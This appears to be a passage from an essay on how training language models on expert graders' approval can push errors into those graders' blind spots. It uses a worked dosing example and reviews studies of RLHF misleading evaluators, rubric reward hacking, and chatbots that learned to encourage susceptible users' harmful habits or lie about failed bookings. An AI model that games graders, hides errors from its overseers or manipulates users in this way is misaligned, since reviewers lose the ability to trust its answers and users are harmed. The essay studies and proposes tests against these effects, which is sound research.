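With the experts' acceptance rates as weights, the first change is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ 0.16 = 0.30, which takes B from 20% to 50%. If b is zero, the change is zero, so selection can only make errors more common if the model already makes them. A large model probably makes most kinds of error occasionally, so this limit rules out few of them.

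Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that learned rewards were often higher for answers that agreed with the user's false belief, and that this difference predicted which way the model's behaviour drifted. They also show that picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect without any training. This is one risk when people choose the best of several attempts at a proof, as OpenAI's team sometimes did for First Proof.

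### What happens to the correct answers

The table above leaves out the correct answers, which experts also reward. Suppose that half of the answers are correct at the start, and that experts accept 90% of correct answers and novices 70%. These are the results for every 1,000 answers:

| Round | Wrong answers, trained on experts | Of these, kind B | Wrong answers experts accept | Wrong answers, trained on novices | Wrong answers novices accept |
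|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 100 | 80 | 500 | 300 |
| 1 | 151 | 75 | 38 | 462 | 277 |
| 2 | 47 | 38 | 16 | 424 | 254 |

The experts' false acceptance rate still roughly doubles, from 16% to 34%, but the number of wrong answers they accept falls from 80 to 16. Even B errors become rarer, although they make up a larger share of the errors that are left. A patient would be far better off with this model than with the one trained on novices. But a developer who measured the experts' catch rate at 84% before training might still rely on that figure after the rate had fallen to 66%.

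This favorable result depends on the model being able to write correct answers. When a question is too hard for the model, all its answers are wrong, and training can only replace one kind of error with another. The first table then applies in full. So the effect should be strongest on questions at the limit of the model's ability, where developers also most need specialists.

The example makes other simplifying assumptions. Its experts never learn, but real experts might notice that creatinine values are often wrong and start to check them. Its experts also all miss the same kind of error. If each missed a different kind, their combined acceptance rates would be more even and B would spread more slowly. The example also leaves out the limit developers usually put on how far training can move a model from its starting point, which could stop the process early.

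### Programs that pass the evaluators' tests

The best-known experiment on whether training a model makes its errors harder for people to catch used small models that are now several years old. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, judge programs written for competition-style problems. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs.

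The researchers had too few human grades of programs to train on, so they built a reward that imitated the evaluators. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed a problem's two simplest tests, out of an average of 34. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63).

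After training, the programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the evaluators accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones, up from 29.6%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

Some of the change came from the kinds of faults that remained. The evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash in unusual cases, and the trained model wrote less of it. In one problem, people queue for cinema tickets with banknotes of different values, and the program has to decide whether the clerk can always give change. The untrained model's program looked two places back in the queue without checking that anyone was there, and evaluators spotted this easily. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such fault, and it passed all five tests evaluators wrote.

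This is much like losing the A errors and keeping the B errors, and it doesn't require anything like an intention to hide faults. A program that crashes will often fail even a simple test, so training removes crashes, which is an improvement in itself. But the trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job). Evaluators therefore relied more on their tests, which the programs could pass.

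In Wen and colleagues' second task, 35 evaluators hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. False acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every test. Those models became more accurate, and the evaluators' false acceptance rate rose much less. Most of the original rise therefore seems to come from using two tests instead of the full set, rather than from training itself.

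The experiment provides little evidence about expertise, because the researchers did not vary the evaluators' ability. Better programmers might not have been fooled by the trained model, or they might have missed different faults. The reward for the programs also did not come from the evaluators' own verdicts.

### A failed replication

Later work has undermined part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that, in the passage task, the model in training received only the beginning of each passage. They estimated that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

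When the researchers reran the original set-up with one of the two rewards, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell.

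The contrast between the full and the cut passages fits the difference between the two tables above. A model earns rewards by finding the correct answer when it can, but otherwise it has little to improve except its argument.

Wen and colleagues told the replicators that the limits were deliberate, since people in a hurry can't check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits, and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs. Real graders do sometimes lack the information they need, so the flawed version has some use as a model of bad grading, but it can't show what ordinary training does.

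Nobody seems to have repeated or overturned the programming result, the rise from 29.6% to 47.9%. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat either study with human evaluators. They did find that the training code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They still consider the general risk plausible, especially for future models.

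### Tests and rubrics with gaps

A weak set of software tests can stand in for a grader with a fixed blind spot, because it passes the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python tasks. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing a separate set of about 105.

The weak tests rewarded wrong programs from the start, but over 400 steps of training the frequency of those programs stayed flat in two families of models and fell in the third. In the main family, the copies trained on the weak tests ended only 0.2 percentage points behind the other copies on new tasks. An audit in that family confirmed errors in only about 48% of the programs that the stricter tests had flagged as wrongly rewarded, so the stricter tests had overcounted them.

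This counts against the claim that training always drives errors into a grader's blind spots. Correct programs earned the same reward as wrong ones that passed, so training didn't favour the wrong ones. But the tasks were short and the models tiny by current standards, and Zhang doesn't claim that the result holds for longer tasks or larger models. He also cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors in the checking of arithmetic. Systematic errors, the type that includes expert blind spots, did far more damage than random ones and in some runs made performance collapse.

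*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical model trained on rubrics, with a strong model checking its answers against each criterion. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The training improved the qualities the rubric covered at the expense of others it left out.

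A rubric written by specialists will miss whatever they didn't think to ask for. For example, a pharmacologist who assumes that a creatinine value is copied correctly may not write a criterion about it. The judges were all AI models, so the comparison can't show which answers a physician would have preferred or which were medically correct.

### Learning who is grading

A model can also behave differently towards different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and only some of them gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use.

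Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from clues in the conversation. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, a model trained with 2% susceptible users looked no worse than the original, because the tests didn't contain those clues.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid graders are harder to exploit individually. The model usually has no information about who will grade an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work across the whole group. They make an exception for graders who talk to the model themselves. Alice Chiao, Mercor's emergency physician, is one such grader.

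The subject of a question might also indicate who will grade the answer. If a developer sends questions about creatinine clearance to pharmacologists and questions about colds to general graders, a model could learn to include tidy equations in answers to the first and use a warm tone in answers to the second. Different rewards on different questions would be enough to teach it this, even if it had no concept of a pharmacologist. This is speculation, since the simulated users differed in how easily they were led, not in what they knew.

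### Trained writers who came to prefer AI prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Experts and other readers then compared the same AI passages with human ones, without knowing which was which. Some of the AI passages came from models given only instructions and examples, and others from versions of ChatGPT that were each fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works.

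The table gives odds ratios. Above 1, readers favoured the AI passage, and below 1 they favoured the human one.

| Readers | Judgement | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers (28) | Writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Trained writers (28) | Match to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers (516) | Writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General readers (516) | Match to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

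The trained writers' strong preference for human prose reversed. They chose the AI passages for quality about 58% of the time, compared with 70% for general readers.

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers liked a passage less the more easily software could identify it as AI writing. Stylistic features such as clichés explained about 16% of that link. General readers didn't mark passages down this way. After fine-tuning, the software flagged 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and the stylistic features explained almost none of the link. Fine-tuning had removed features that the trained writers were sensitive to and most readers ignored.

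The experts' preference for the AI's version doesn't show that they were fooled, because it may simply be better. A paragraph in the style of Annie Ernaux has no correct answer to check it against, so a reader who prefers the AI's version hasn't accepted an error. If a dosing answer recommends 40 mg and that is too much for the patient, it is wrong however well the explanation reads. The researchers also trained the models on books, not on readers' grades, so the reversal didn't come from selection by expert approval. At most, the study suggests that experts who recognise poor work by its style could lose that signal when the style improves.

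### Changing the panel

One response is to mix experts with other graders, and the dosing example can show when this would help. How fast B takes over depends on how many times more often graders accept B than A, and for the experts that ratio is four. Suppose a novice joins each expert and the model earns a reward only if both accept. If their judgements are independent, they jointly accept 6% of A errors and 24% of B errors. The panel is stricter, but the ratio is still four because the novice accepts both errors equally often, so B takes over just as fast.

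A second grader changes the mix only if they make different mistakes from the expert, but they don't have to be better than the expert on any type of error. Someone who accepts 90% of A errors and 45% of B errors is worse than the expert on both, but the two graders both accept only 9% of A errors and 18% of B errors. This lowers the ratio to two, so after two rounds B makes up 50% of the wrong answers instead of 80%. A mixed panel could therefore help in training even if the strong version of the second view is false and novices never outperform experts.

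Graders from adjacent fields seem more promising, since they know enough to reject errors but may check different parts of an answer. A kidney specialist who always starts with the creatinine value might accept 40% of A errors and 10% of B errors. If both she and the pharmacologist had to accept an answer, 4% of each type of error would get through, and the ratio of A to B errors would stay the same.

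Requiring both graders to agree means rejecting more correct answers. If each independently accepts 90% of correct answers, they jointly accept only 81%. Graders outside their speciality may also reject sound work for bad reasons, as some mathematicians did when a proof relied on a theorem they didn't know. In training, such rejections would teach the model to avoid correct methods that one of the graders doesn't know.

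A panel can't remove errors that all its members miss. Suppose 1% of the wrong answers are of a third kind, C, which the pharmacologist and the kidney specialist each accept 40% of the time. Both would accept 16% of these, four times the rate at which both accept the other wrong answers. C's share of the wrong answers would rise to 4%, 14%, 39% and 72% over four rounds.

Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they added a second judge, another language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In another, the chatbot had been telling users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the second judge, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The judge often left these conversations in the training data.

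### Checking against the truth

Checking answers against ground truth avoids the problem of shared blind spots, if someone has the ground truth. The control in Wen and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that it works. Developers also don't have to check every answer. Suppose that in the dosing example someone checks a random half of the accepted answers against the label and the patient's chart, and withdraws the reward from every wrong one. Experts and checkers together then pass 5% of A errors and 20% of B errors. B errors still come to dominate the wrong answers, because the ratio between the two pass rates hasn't changed, but after two rounds only 12 answers in 1,000 are wrong instead of 47.

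Checking is most useful where it targets the errors that graders miss. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop agreement with false beliefs from growing in training. A developer could similarly penalise answers that exploit a known blind spot in expert graders, but the experts on the panel are badly placed to discover their own blind spots. Outsiders who check a sample of approved answers slowly, with sources, might be better at finding these blind spots than at grading every answer.

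For many expert questions, though, the only answer key is one that other specialists write, and it can share the panel's blind spots.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Wen and colleagues trained a model against evaluators at one level of expertise, and Chakrabarty and colleagues used readers at two levels but didn't train on their verdicts. In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model on novices' grades and another on experts' grades, using the same set of questions. New groups of novices and experts would then grade both copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote each one. The researchers would know the correct answers but wouldn't show them to any of the graders.

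With the invented rates from the dosing example, two rounds of training would give these false acceptance rates:

| Graders | Model trained on novices' grades | Model trained on experts' grades |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 60% |
| Experts | 16% | 34% |

The main comparison is along the bottom row. If experts accepted wrong answers more often from the model trained on experts than from the other model, training on their approval would have moved the errors towards their blind spots, whereas equal rates would mean it had not. If experts accepted more of the expert-trained model's wrong answers than novices did, the result would support the strong version of the second view. Letting half of each group check answers against sources would also test the third view.

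The researchers would need to compare wrong answers to the same questions, because the model trained on experts' grades would probably get more questions right and err mainly on the hardest ones. Experts might then miss more of its errors just because the questions were hard. The researchers would also need to count how many correct answers each group of graders rejected. They could train a third copy of the model on true correctness to measure how much of any change came from the grades.

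Cost may be one reason nobody has done this. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 judged examples for one of their rewards. At ten minutes each, grading that many would take about 1,420 hours and cost roughly $156,000 to $355,000 at the rates Mercor advertises for physicians.

An existing public dataset would make parts of the experiment cheaper. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which workers with different levels of expertise compared answers to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements for each comparison. Researchers could train one reward model on the more expert workers' judgements and another on the rest, then see which kinds of answers each model scored highly. But the workers recorded which answers they preferred, so researchers would still have to establish which were correct.

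*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a way to track the change during training. Two AI judges grade the model's answers every 20 steps. One supplies the reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. The gap between their grades measures how far the first has come to overrate the answers. Experts and novices could replace the judges at a few points in training, which would require far fewer human grades than training the model on human grades.

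Researchers could also try out the whole design with AI judges first. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge, train a model against it and look for when the model begins to exploit them. They study how much a model gains from each bias and also how easily it discovers the bias, which the dosing example ignores. Researchers could give one judge the experts' acceptance rates from that example and another judge the novices'. This would test whether errors spread in real training as the arithmetic predicts, but finding out which errors human experts miss would still require testing the experts themselves.
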